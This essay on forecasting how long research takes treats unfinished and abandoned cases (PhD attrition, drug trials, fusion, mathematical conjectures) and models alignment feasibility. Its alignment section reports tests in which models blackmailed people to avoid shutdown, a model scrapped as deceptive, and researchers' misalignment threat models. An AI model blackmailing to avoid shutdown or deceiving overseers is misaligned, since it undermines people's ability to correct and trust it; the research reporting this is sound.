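Estimates of the share of software projects that are abandoned don't all count the same thing. *The risk factors affecting to the software quality failures* (2017) cites a survey in which El Emam and Koru found that 15.5% of projects in 2005 and 11.5% in 2007 ended before delivering anything. *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (2025) cites Charette's estimate that organizations abandon 5% to 15% of projects before or shortly after delivery. In *A study in project failure*, BCS, the British professional body for computing, reports that almost one in four of 214 information-systems projects in the European Union were abandoned.

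The best-known figures come from the Standish Group, a consulting firm that put outright failures at 31% in 1994. Arcidiacono (2026) finds very little change between the firm's figure of about 19%, from an analysis of 2017, and its data for 2020 to 2024. He treats these failures as cancellations. But the firm's *The CHAOS Manifesto* (2011), which gives 21% for 2010, also counts delivered systems that nobody ever used, so the share of cancellations alone must be lower. Critics also complain that the firm doesn't disclose its methods.

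Some surveys leave out cancelled projects because they ask only about completed ones. Varajão and Trigo, in *Assessing IT Project Success*, asked project managers about their last completed project, and about 90% of the 193 respondents rated its success above the middle of the scale. Gemino, Reich and Sauer (2007), in *Beyond Chaos*, asked 412 British managers about the last project they had completed or abandoned, and found that 67% of the projects came close to their targets for budget, schedule and scope. The two surveys measured success differently, so only part of the gap can come from including abandoned projects.

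The 58% uplift for IT schedules is enough for 80% of the projects that finish. If about 15% of software projects are abandoned, it is enough for only 68% of the projects that start. To cover 80% of the projects that start, a manager would need the 94th percentile of the finishers' overruns, far out in the tail.

### Three reasons for a missing finish

A case is censored if nobody knows its finishing time because it had stopped, or was still running, when observation ended. Discarding such cases distorts the result. *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (2022) examined how long volunteer-built software lasts before its developers abandon it, and about 62% of the projects were censored. The researchers kept each of these in the calculation for as long as they had observed it, then removed it without counting it as abandoned. If they had used only the abandoned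 projects, software would have looked much shorter-lived than it is.

*Composite end points and competing risks analysis*, an article on medical trials, gives three reasons why a patient may be censored: the researchers lose contact, the study ends before anything happens, or another event makes the event being studied impossible. Projects can have no recorded finish for similar reasons, and each reason supports a different conclusion.

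Projects that are still running, like those of the four thesis students who hadn't finished when Buehler's records stopped, give only a minimum for the overrun. If a group planned two years and is still working after six, its overrun ratio is at least 3.

Some projects stop for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a sponsor going bankrupt because of losses elsewhere or a war reaching the site. A forecaster can tell how long such a project had gone without finishing but not how it would have fared afterward, and so can treat it like a project that was still running.

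Teams or funders abandon some projects because the work is going badly. Had these projects continued, they would probably have taken longer than the rest or never finished. Treating them like projects that lost a sponsor for unrelated reasons makes the remaining projects look more representative than they are.

People who record cancellations don't always separate these reasons. In a survey for the information-systems association ISACA, respondents said their organizations had canceled IT projects because business needs had changed (29.9%), because the project didn't deliver as promised (23.4%), because it was no longer a priority (14.4%) or because it had gone over budget (13.2%). A changed need is mostly unrelated to whether a team could have built the system, and a broken promise isn't. But a project can lose its priority because it is late. (In its report on the survey, *IT project failure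 rife, survey finds*, the news site ITPro says that nearly half of IT projects never reach full implementation. The 43.3% behind this is the share of respondents whose organization had recently canceled projects, which is a different thing.)

Projects that failed are probably harder to distinguish from projects that lost funding in research. Funders often withdraw money from work that seems to be getting nowhere, so "lost funding" can be a polite way of describing failure.

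### Two ways to keep unfinished cases in

The Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of cases still unfinished over time. For each date on which a case finishes, n is the number of cases still running just before that date and d is the number that finish on it. The fraction that doesn't finish on that date is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these fractions for all finishing dates up to time t gives the share unfinished at t, and subtracting this from 1 gives the share finished. A censored case counts in n until people stop observing it.

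Leaving an abandoned project out of the data is harmless only if it had the same prospects as the projects still running. If the abandoned projects were the weaker ones, the resulting estimates will be too optimistic.

Cumulative incidence drops this assumption for abandoned cases by counting abandonment as a separate outcome. For each finishing date, the calculation multiplies d/n by the share of all starters who had neither finished nor given up just before that date. The sum of these products up to time t is the probability that a starter has finished by then. Abandoned cases never return to the pool, so the shares that finish, give up and continue always add up to 100%.

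*Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* (Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues, 2011) compares the Kaplan–Meier and cumulative incidence methods on five patients with artificial hips. One patient dies after three years, one has the implant replaced after five, another dies after seven, and two are alive at ten years with the implant intact. The two methods give different estimates of the chance that an implant fails within ten years. By the time of the only failure, one patient has died and four remain, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate is one in four, or 25%. The cumulative incidence is a quarter of the 80% of patients who remain, which is 20%, or one patient in five. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is higher because it treats the patient who died early as someone whose implant could still have failed.

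In real data, the gap between the Kaplan–Meier estimate and the cumulative incidence depends on how many cases leave. Among 84,843 hip operations in a Danish register, 11.4% of the patients had died after five years, and the estimates of implant failure were 4.3% by Kaplan–Meier and 4.1% by cumulative incidence. After ten years, 18.4% had died, and the estimates were 8.5% and 7.2%.

In project data, finishing corresponds to implant failure, and giving up corresponds to death. Suppose that four of ten curriculum teams gave up before any of the others finished. By the seventh year only six teams remain in the count, and as they finish, the Kaplan–Meier estimate climbs to 100%, the same result as if the four had been left out of the data. The cumulative incidence climbs to 60%. A planner who uses Kaplan–Meier because it "includes" unfinished cases may therefore have corrected nothing if most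 of those who give up do so early.

Ranstam and colleagues consider the Kaplan–Meier figure suitable for a patient deciding on surgery, who cares about the implant only while alive, and cumulative incidence suitable for whoever allocates a health budget, because patients who have died won't need another operation. A research funder who wants to know the chance of having a result by 2032 is in the same position as the budget holder. Someone who can guarantee that the work won't stop may prefer Kaplan–Meier, which *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes as estimating the chances in an ideal world without the competing events. That estimate makes sense for a team that lost its sponsor, but much less for one that gave up because its method didn't work, since guaranteed funding wouldn't have fixed the method.

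When records show why projects stopped, a forecaster can treat those that lost their sponsor for unrelated reasons as censored and count failure as an outcome. The same method works with elapsed time divided by estimated time instead of years, which gives a distribution of overrun ratios that includes unfinished projects.

### Doctoral students followed from the start

Either method requires researchers to list the cases at the start. According to the National Research Council's *The Path to the Ph.D* (1996), the most accurate way to measure attrition among doctoral students is to take a group who start together and look at the same group later. Universities have done this for decades, so their records of doctoral students are among the few records of research work that include the people who left.

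*Ph.D. Completion and Attrition* (Sowell, 2008) presents the Council of Graduate Schools' figures for about 12,000 students who entered American programs between 1992 and 1995. The first two columns below come from Sowell. The third comes from applying the Kaplan–Meier steps to those two, with students who left treated as censored, and the fourth comes from counting only the students who finished within ten years.

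| Years since entry | Finished | Left | Finished, by Kaplan–Meier | Finished, as a share of ten-year finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 20% | 6% | 9% |
| 4 | 11% | 23% | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | 23% | 25% | 29% | 40% |
| 6 | 36% | 27% | 47% | 63% |
| 7 | 46% | 28% | 61% | 81% |
| 8 | 51% | 29% | 69% | 89% |
| 9 | 55% | 30% | 75% | 96% |
| 10 | 57% | 31% | 78% | 100% |

Among students who finish, the median finishing time is in the sixth year, but it takes until the eighth year for half of all entrants to finish. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the median is in the seventh year. An adviser who relied on graduates' records would underestimate the time for new students by about two years, and any optimism on the students' part would add to the error.

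After ten years, 57% of entrants had finished, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate is about 78%. If the students who left had no chance of a doctorate, 57% would have finished even if nobody had been allowed to leave. If they were as promising as the students who stayed, about 78% would have. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the counts alone.

The students who remain also change over time. Among those still enrolled at the start of the year, about 27% finished during the seventh year and about 13% during the tenth. These percentages are yearly hazard rates, where a hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an unfinished task gets finished. A student in the tenth year is therefore further from finishing, on average, than one in the seventh, despite three more years of work.

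Ten-year completion rates varied widely by field. They were 78% in civil engineering, 51% in mathematics and 41% in computer science. Because fewer than half of computer science entrants finished within ten years, ten years of records cannot show the median finishing time for all entrants in that field.

Newer figures from other countries are similar. Statistics Canada's infographic *The doctoral degree experience in Canada* (2025) reports that 52% of students who enrolled in 2011/12 had graduated within six years and 72% within ten. It also reports that 88% of students who took one year off graduated within ten years of enrolling, compared with 14% of those who took four or more years off. A short break is evidently no sign of failure, but a long one usually turns out to be permanent. Anyone who keeps a record of research projects will likewise have to decide when a pause counts as an end.

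According to the Australian Department of Education's *Higher Degrees by Research Completions Cohort Analysis, 2007-2017*, a full-time research doctorate is designed to take four years, but only 15.4% of the domestic doctoral students who started in 2014 had finished after four years (some of them were studying part-time). Among domestic research students who started in 2009, including master's students, 61.6% had finished after nine years, 5.6% were still enrolled and 32.8% had left without finishing. The completion rate was 70.6% for full-time students and 44.1% for part-time students, so the median time to completion, counting everyone who started, was known only for full-time students.

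Finishing a doctorate is still easier than answering an open research question. A student whose first question leads nowhere can choose another, and examiners will accept a partial answer. The degree counts as finished in either case, so the doctoral dropout rate probably understates how often a line of research ends without an answer.

### How much the missing cases matter

One could object that few megaprojects stop once construction has begun, so leaving out the abandoned ones hardly changes the statistics. For railways this is probably right. If 5% of started railways were abandoned, a budget with a 50% chance of being met would have to allow for the 52.6th percentile of cost overruns among completed railways, instead of the 50th. By interpolation in Flyvbjerg's rail distribution, the uplift would rise from 40% to between 41% and 42%. For an 80% chance, it would rise from 57% to about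 62%. Other uncertainties in those uplifts, such as which projects belong in the class, are much larger.

This reassurance doesn't carry over to research, partly because megaprojects get finished for reasons that research doesn't share. Juarez Cornelio and colleagues describe escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep spending on a failing course because of what has already gone into it. When leaks flooded the excavation for Amsterdam's North–South metro line, the city halted construction for months, then carried on despite the delays and extra cost because too much had already gone into the line to stop. Most research groups have no comparable unfinished construction, so they can drop a question at the end of a grant, often without anyone outside the group noticing.

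Engineering and research projects also stop for different reasons. Technology was a listed cause in two of the 30 terminated megaprojects, which suggests that the others could have been built if politics and money had allowed. So it isn't absurd to make the Kaplan–Meier assumption that the stopped projects were technically as sound as the rest. Researchers often stop because the method didn't work or the question turned out to be badly posed, and then the assumption fails. Research therefore probably has more missing cases, and leaving them out distorts the statistics more.

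It is hard to say how many research agendas are abandoned, because hardly anybody lists agendas at the start. The 40% abandonment figure for curriculum teams is one expert's recollection, and the 31% figure for American doctoral students is for a degree that universities designed to be finishable. If either share of research projects is never finished, no date has an 80% chance of completion. The closest thing to a record of abandonment in alignment research is the history of closed teams. A table of finishing times would omit those, as well as unsolved mathematical conjectures.

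By backing several teams, a funder can again have a date by which the work is 80% likely to be done. Suppose two teams match the curriculum teams' record, each with a 60% chance of finishing and a finishing time spread evenly over seven to ten years. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one finishes is 84%, and it passes 80% after about 9.8 years. Independence is a reasonable assumption for textbooks, because one team's divorces and illnesses don't affect another team's. It is less reasonable for two teams working on the same research question, because if their methods can't answer it, both will fail however long the funder waits.

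## Tasks known to be possible and questions that may have no answer

Teams have a feasibility problem when the methods they are considering can't answer their question at all.

Whether a task is possible depends on the means allowed and the goal. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody can square a circle with only a ruler and compass, but it is easy if rolling a wheel along the paper is also allowed. A machine that produces fusion energy for a few seconds may be possible even if a fusion plant that sells electricity at a profit is not.

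### From a road to systems more capable than people

Road builders are almost certain from the start that the road can be built, because their engineers have built other roads. They don't know what it will cost or when it will open. Voters or a bankrupt contractor can still end the project, but builders rarely discover halfway through that a road is impossible.

The first Moon landing was less certain. When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to a landing within the decade, the United States had sent one astronaut into space, for fifteen minutes. Physicists could calculate the speed and fuel the trip required, and a Soviet probe had already hit the Moon. But NASA had no rocket large enough, and the plan it chose in 1962 required docking two spacecraft, which nobody had done. Two astronauts landed in July 1969, within the deadline.

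Physicists have known since the first hydrogen bomb that people can release fusion energy, and in December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fuel capsule than its lasers had delivered to it. Nobody has yet shown that a fusion power plant is possible. In January 2026 the energy writer Dan Yurman pointed out that none of the 53 firms pursuing fusion in the United States had sustained a net energy gain in a prototype, and a commercial plant would have to run around the clock for decades. Commonwealth Fusion has since published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, its planned 400-megawatt plant. According to Slashdot's *Commonwealth Fusion Makes the Physics Case For Its 400 MW Reactor*, the papers suggest that ARC could produce more energy than it consumes. This is a calculation by people who understand the physics well, but the company is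 still building the smaller machine that has to come first.

A drug candidate is a molecule that has looked promising in the laboratory and in animals. Its developers know that drugs can treat disease, and often that a similar molecule works. They run trials to find out whether this one is safe and effective in people. A candidate probably has a much lower chance of success than a fusion plant, but its chance is much better known because thousands of earlier candidates have been through the same kinds of trials.

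AI developers know they can train current models to behave well most of the time. Nobody knows whether the same methods, or any methods, will align systems more capable than people in every area, because nobody has had such a system to try them on. Alignment researchers have no earlier success to point to, as road builders do, no settled theory from which to calculate the answer, as the Moon program had, and no count of past attempts, as drug developers have.

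### A model with two parameters

The simplest model that separates feasibility from speed has two parameters. Let π be the chance that the aim is achievable (a probability here, not the circle constant), and let λ be the hazard rate if it is. If λ is constant, the chance that an achievable aim is still unachieved after t years is e^(−λt). The chance of success by time t is therefore

F(t) = π(1 − e^(−λt))

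Suppose the probability π that an aim is achievable is 0.6, and the success rate λ for an achievable aim is 0.1 a year, so that it takes ten years on average. The chance of success within ten years is 0.6 × 0.632, or 38%.

Suppose that ten years pass without success. There was a 40% chance that the aim was unachievable and a 22% chance (0.6 × 0.368) that it was achievable but would take more than ten years. The achievable cases make up 36% of the combined 62%, so π falls from 60% to 36%. The chance of success in the next ten years is then 0.356 × 0.632, or 22%.

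If π is 1, the chance for the next ten years stays at 63%, however many decades have passed. The table gives the same calculation for other starting values, all with λ at 0.1.

| π at the start | Success within 10 years | π after 10 years without success | Success in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 100% | 63% |
| 90% | 57% | 77% | 49% |
| 60% | 38% | 36% | 22% |
| 30% | 19% | 14% | 9% |

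Planners can use an overrun multiplier to adjust λ but not π, because the multiplier comes from finished tasks, all of which were achievable. If they learn that achievable tasks of this kind take twice as long as people forecast, they should halve λ to 0.05, which moves the 38% chance of success from year ten to year twenty. Whatever the multiplier, the chance of success in the example never exceeds 60%, which is also the share of curriculum teams that did not give up.

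A constant hazard rate is a crude assumption. No drug gets approved in its first month of trials, and a research field may speed up as it learns. But the formula still works if one replaces 1 − e^(−λt) with any distribution of finishing times for achievable aims. π multiplies the whole distribution, and the overrun statistics are evidence only about the finishing times.

### Drugs, where the two numbers are public

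Drug researchers report the chance of success and the time taken as separate numbers. For example, *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) estimates both from 406,038 trial records covering more than 21,000 compounds.

The latest industry-wide approval rate comes from Citeline, a company that tracks drug trials. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that a drug entering Phase I, the first trials in people, had a 6.7% chance of eventual approval from 2014 to 2023. This is the product of four rates: 47% of programs got through Phase I, 28% through Phase II, and 55% through Phase III, and regulators eventually approved 92% of the drugs that companies filed. The usual benchmark had been about 10%, from a 2014 article. Chancellor (2024), a director at Citeline, gives that article's exact figure as 10.4%.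 Multiplying rates for separate phases can bias the total, so Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, compared the number of drugs that entered Phase I with the number approved.

Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials and sells data to drug companies. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives medians of 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024.

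About 6.7% of drugs entering Phase I are eventually approved, and the median time to approval for those drugs is ten years, so roughly 3.4% of entrants are approved within ten years. This estimate is rough because the rates and durations describe somewhat different groups of drugs. If every program took 50% longer, the median would rise to 15 years, but the eventual approval rate would still be 6.7%.

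Drug development took about a year longer in 2025 than in 2024, but Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that success rates across the industry didn't change. The delay came from longer trials and longer gaps between them. The average time to enroll patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months, and slow enrollment delays a drug whether or not it works. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps grew by three months.

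Roland also describes a case in which the success rate improved but the speed apparently didn't. Small drug companies that used AI, mostly to design molecules, had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years, well above that of comparable companies that didn't use AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II. The sample is small, and too few of the AI users' programs have reached Phase III for a comparison. An analyst who tracked only how long programs took would have missed the improvement.

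The approval rate is still an imperfect estimate of π. Norstella notes that companies drop many drugs that are neither the first nor the best of their kind because they wouldn't earn enough. Epistemic AI (2026), which sells research software, announced that strategic business decisions were the leading reason for stopping the Phase II and III trials it analyzed. Some of the dropped drugs would have worked, so the share of candidates that could have succeeded is probably higher than 6.7%. These programs are closer to the censored cases in the previous section than to failures.

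The rate also depends on which problems companies choose. More than 75% of programs got through Phase I in 2006–08, and fewer than 40% do now. Norstella attributes the drop partly to better early measurements, which let companies stop a drug sooner when it has no biological effect, and partly to companies taking on diseases with less proven targets. So even with thousands of cases, the historical π is only a starting point for a company trying something new.

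### A reference class for a plant nobody has built

Fusion planners have no such record. *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to fusion power plant cost estimates*, by Brown, Lux and Cowan, describes the reference class that the UK Atomic Energy Authority used for STEP, its planned prototype. In 2023 STEP joined the British government's portfolio of major projects, which must use reference class forecasting. The authority therefore commissioned a class of more than 250 projects from other sectors, together worth over $600 billion, and took the median cost and time overruns from it. Both figures are confidential.

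As a check, Brown and his coauthors looked for public data on projects of similar scale, complexity and novelty, and found few. The initial cost estimates for that group needed an uplift of 118%. The researchers note that a proper reference class needs at least 20 to 30 projects, far more than they had, but still suggest that fusion planners consider adding more than 100% to initial cost estimates.

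Anyone who wants to use the 118% should recompute it first. The same paper gives Crossrail, the new railway across London, a cost increase of 128%, but the estimate rose from £14.8 billion to £18.9 billion, a 28% increase. It gives the High Speed 2 railway an overrun of 260%, but a rise from £48 billion to £125 billion is an overrun of 160%. In both cases the paper reports the new cost as a percentage of the original estimate instead of the percentage increase. If the 118% contains the same mistake, the correct uplift is 18%.

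Only finished projects have final overruns, so even a correct figure could show only how far a working STEP might exceed its planned cost and schedule, not the chance that STEP will work. The most relevant case in the paper, an experimental fusion machine at Princeton called NCSX, has no final cost because the US Department of Energy canceled it. It had run far over estimates that outside experts had checked, largely because its builders underestimated how much rework its high-precision parts would need.

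Brown and colleagues regard the borrowed reference class as a stopgap until data from real fusion projects exist. They warn that there may never be enough plants for good statistics, and that private firms may not share their cost data. Borrowing seems reasonable for the concrete, contractors and planning permission, which STEP will share with other megaprojects. Alignment research has much less in common with those projects, so borrowing their statistics would mainly make a research group's forecasts too optimistic.

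### How hard alignment is

In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic declined to take a side on this. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) placed the difficulty of making advanced AI safe anywhere from very easy to impossible, and divided the range into three scenarios:

- In the optimistic scenario, techniques that already existed were largely sufficient.
- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe was possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort could prevent it.
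- In the pessimistic scenario, the problem was essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI.

In the model, π is 1 in the first two scenarios, which differ in λ, and 0 in the third. An overrun multiplier is useful in the intermediate scenario, nearly pointless in the optimistic one, and misleading in the pessimistic one, where it gives a later date for a result that will never be reached.

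Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, later drew a finer scale of difficulty, with the steam engine near the easy end, the Apollo program further along, and P versus NP, a computer science question open since 1971, near the impossible end. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the company, uses this scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks current models are mostly well aligned, but that alignment could still be as hard as Apollo. He is somewhat skeptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

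His main argument is that researchers have so far met only the easy version of the problem. People can still read what today's models do and judge whether it is acceptable, so they can find faults and train them away. They lose that feedback when a system does things too complex for them to follow. In early 2024 he listed three ways training might produce a badly misaligned model. He put the chance that each would be catastrophic at 5–10% for training on text alone, 10–15% for reinforcement learning that selects a misaligned persona, and 20–25% for extensive training on long tasks in the real world. By late 2025 he had lowered the first to 1–5%. He thought developers had met only mild forms of the second and had barely begun the kind of training that would produce the third. These numbers aren't estimates of 1 − π, because a problem that has a solution can still be catastrophic if the solution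 comes too late.

His colleague Jan Leike is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that simple changes to training worked better than he had feared. For example, in tests that tempt a model to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown, the rate of misbehavior fell to about zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. He agrees with Hubinger that researchers are working "on easy mode" and that aligning a superintelligence is still unsolved. But he argues that people only need to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do that research for them. He argues that they can check its work because they can understand the work of a researcher at their own level.

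Leike attaches to this plan the condition that a human-level automated researcher can work out how to align a superintelligence if people could, so it is a plan for raising λ. Thousands of automated researchers might do a century's work in a few years, but if the aim is beyond human-level research, they will only fail sooner. A reader of the post replied that AI researchers built from one model, or a few closely related ones, would also share their mistakes, with no independent group to catch them. If so, a thousand of them would contribute much less than a thousand separate researchers.

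Leike and Hubinger mainly disagree about how much the good behavior of current models shows about later ones. Anthropic warned in a 2023 essay that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose that current methods had a 95% chance of working this well on today's models if alignment of more capable systems is achievable, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Their success would then raise π only from 60% to 64%. Leike's results would be strong evidence only if an unsolvable problem would probably have become apparent by now, and Hubinger argues that it wouldn't have.

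Others sound much gloomier, though their claims aren't always about π. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". This puts π close to zero for present methods but leaves open what better methods might achieve. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022), also of MIRI, rejects the idea that he is pessimistic because the problem is extraordinarily difficult technically. He says a big reason is that almost nobody works on the parts he considers central. His complaint is closer to a low λ, which more people working on the right problems could raise.

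Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, also thinks the outcome depends heavily on effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites his estimate that political will, international coordination and large investments in safety could cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Someone who believed π was far below 1 could accept a figure that low only by assuming that governments would choose not to build the systems at all.

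Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, does question π itself. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. The following week, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported Russell's view that alignment may not be achievable. The failed tests are a setback for the improving trend that Leike described in January, but one bad model, like several good ones, is weak evidence about whether alignment is possible.

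None of these people gives a value for π, and a value close to 0 or 1 would be hard to defend. Nobody has shown that aligning more capable systems is impossible, as Lindemann did for squaring the circle, and nobody has a theory that shows it can be done, as NASA's engineers had for the trip to the Moon.

### Whether an unknowable number is worth including

A skeptic could say that the model adds nothing. For drugs, π comes from thousands of candidates, but alignment is one question, so its π is a guess. Multiplying a forecast by that guess only makes the guess look scientific.

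But a forecaster who leaves π out has also made a guess, because applying a multiplier to a single date assumes π = 1. This may not matter much for the next few years. With π = 0.6 and λ = 0.1, the chance of success within ten years is 38%, and a forecaster who assumes π = 1 can get the same 38% by lowering λ to about 0.048. But by thirty years the first forecast gives 57% and the second 76%, and by a hundred years they give 60% and 99%. Someone deciding whether to hold back an AI system until the research succeeds would act differently on these forecasts, since under the second the research nearly always succeeds if they wait long enough.

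The choice of π also affects how to spend money now. Suppose ten teams, each with λ = 0.1, pursue one method that has a 60% chance of being workable. Their chance of success within ten years is also 60%, because with so many teams the only real risk is that the method can't work. If instead one team pursues each of two methods, with independent 60% chances of being workable, the chance of success is 61%. In this example, adding one team on a second method helps about as much as adding nine teams to the first, which a funder who considers only speed would miss.

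The skeptic is right that nobody can measure π from a single unfinished question, since ten years of failure may mean that the aim is impossible or just that it is slow. In its essay, Anthropic calls the failure of safety techniques a key indicator that the problem is insoluble, but the strength of that indicator depends on λ. If achievable problems take ten years on average, a failed decade lowers π from 60% to 36%. If they take a hundred years on average, it lowers π only to 58%.

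## How long mathematical conjectures have taken to resolve

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that somebody thinks is true but nobody has proved. Research on a conjecture is open-ended, but unlike most open-ended research it has a clear completion criterion (a test, fixed in advance, for whether a task is finished). The work is finished when somebody proves or disproves the statement. Mathematicians also keep lists of unresolved conjectures, so the record includes the unfinished cases that project databases leave out.

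Either a proof or a disproof resolves a conjecture. Spektrum's *Jacobi-Vermutung* reports that in 2026 an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old question in algebraic geometry, by finding a counterexample. Whether the goal is achievable therefore matters less for conjectures than for alignment, where a proof of impossibility would end the research without producing the desired method. The record of conjectures also contains no planners' estimates, so it provides waiting times but no overrun ratios.

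### A rate of 1% a year

In December 2010, *New Scientist* published a forecast for P versus NP by Arbesman and Courtland. They looked at how long 18 mathematical problems had taken to solve and concluded that P versus NP had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. A reader objected that their sample left out unsolved problems.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, included both solved and unsolved conjectures. They searched for the year each conjecture on Wikipedia's list was stated and the year, if any, it was resolved. They could date 144, of which 60 had been resolved and 84 were still open in January 2012.

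The average wait of the 60 would be a poor estimate of the true mean, partly because the number of new conjectures has grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population. Most conjectures are therefore young, and a young conjecture can't yet have had a long wait. Let a be the growth rate of new conjectures and λ the yearly hazard rate of resolution. Only conjectures at least τ years old can have waited τ years. These are rarer by a factor of e^(−aτ), and only a share e^(−λτ) of conjectures stay open that long. The recorded waits and the ages of the open conjectures therefore both follow an exponential distribution with rate a + λ. If a is 0.02 and λ is 0.01, the resolved conjectures will have waited 33 years on average, although the true mean is 100.

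The same model gives a quick estimate of λ. The ratio of resolved to open conjectures should be λ/a, so λ is a times that ratio. For all 144 conjectures, λ is 0.02 × 60/84, or 0.014, which gives a mean wait of 70 years.

Hisano and Sornette didn't trust the full list, though, because the number of open conjectures on it fell by less than 2% with each year of age. That can't happen on a complete list, even if nobody ever resolves anything. Some younger conjectures had to be missing, probably because a conjecture rarely becomes famous until it has gone unresolved for a while. They removed every wait or age under 20 years, which left 42 resolved and 80 open conjectures. The quick estimate then gives 0.0105 a year, and their own simulations gave a best fit of about 0.01, or a mean wait of 100 years.

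The model still fits imperfectly. Under it, both sets of waits should thin out at 3% a year, but after the cut they thinned out at about 2%, and half a dozen resolved conjectures were clear outliers. Three other families of distribution fitted about as well. Hisano and Sornette write that mathematics has changed too much, and the data are too few and incomplete, to support a meaningful conclusion. They say only that they can't reject the simple model.

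They nevertheless used it to revise the forecast for P versus NP, to a 41% chance of a solution by 2024. They say this allows for the growing number of mathematicians, but it is also what a constant 1% a year gives for the 53 years from 1971, when the question was first stated, to 2024. By 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution. For a question still open in 2012, the same rate gives only 11%. (2024 passed without a solution.)

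### When the rate itself changes

The growth in conjectures is fairly easy to correct for. Growth in λ is harder, because a list of dates can't show it directly.

Suppose the chance of resolving a conjecture stated in 1900 starts at 0.31% a year and grows by 2% a year, as more people work on it with better tools. The annual chance reaches 2.3% by 2000 but averages 1% over the century. A forecaster who fits a constant rate to a hundred years of such data will give a conjecture still open in 2000 a 10% chance of being resolved in the next ten years, when the true chance is 23%.

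In their simulations, Hisano and Sornette assume that the number of conjectures grows as fast as the number of mathematicians, so each conjecture gets about the same attention in every century. That seems doubtful for famous problems, which attract far more than an equal share. The assumption also leaves out the effects of computers, journals and everything mathematicians have learned since 1600, when the data begin.

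### Remembered conjectures

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a similar exercise by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020, and drew a Kaplan–Meier curve, which needs no assumption about how the number of conjectures grew.

An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, the time by which half the conjectures are resolved, closely fitted AI Impacts' data. This is equivalent to a mean of 169 years. Hisano and Sornette's mean is 100 years, equivalent to a half-life of 69 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.7, although both began with Wikipedia.

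Neither method can correct for which conjectures people remember. Bergal points out that people are perhaps more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make waits look shorter. Especially hard conjectures may be more notable, which would make waits look longer. Nobody has measured either effect, so it isn't clear which is larger. Questions that mathematicians answer within days of raising them never get onto the list, so the average for all mathematical questions must be much shorter than 100 years.

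For a research planner, whether to compare against famous conjectures or all questions matters more than which of the two fits to use. A 1% chance per year of being resolved may be right for a question that many good people have already failed to answer, but it is wrong for an ordinary research question.

### Laplace's rule and a test of it

If conjectures are resolved at a constant rate, one that has been open for 150 years is as likely to be resolved next year as one stated last week. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the starting point of Davidson's semi-informative priors, a long record of failure is evidence that a conjecture is hard. The rule assumes that, before any attempts, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

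If a year counts as one trial, a conjecture open for n years has a chance of 1/(n + 2) of being resolved in the next. Multiplying the chances of failure year by year gives a simple result for the next k years:

chance of resolution within k years = k/(n + k + 1)

One rule predicts that a conjecture will remain open for about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a conjecture that has been open for 50 years has a 16% chance of being resolved in the next 10 years and a 50% chance in the next 51. The probability approaches 1 over longer periods, so the rule assumes that somebody will eventually resolve every conjecture.

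According to Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, the length of a trial in Laplace's rule is arbitrary. This is a serious problem for a new conjecture, because the rule gives a 50% chance of resolution in the first year if each year is a trial, 92% if each month is, and 99.7% if each day is. For a conjecture open for 20 years, the choice of trial length hardly matters, since yearly trials give a 4.5% chance of resolution in the next year and monthly trials give 4.7%.

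*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, describes a test on 206 open conjectures from a Wikipedia list. His data files, *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (Sempere, 2022), date the list to November 1, 2022. Fixing the list in advance removes one of the memory biases, because a conjecture can't get onto it by being solved later. Sempere used Laplace's rule to calculate each conjecture's chance of being resolved, then simulated how many of them mathematicians would resolve. The table compares his intervals with the numbers that the two constant rates imply for 206 conjectures.

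| Forecast for 206 open conjectures | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 90% interval | 6 to 16 | 11 to 24 | 23 to 40 |
| Hisano and Sornette's rate, expected number | 6 | 10 | 20 |
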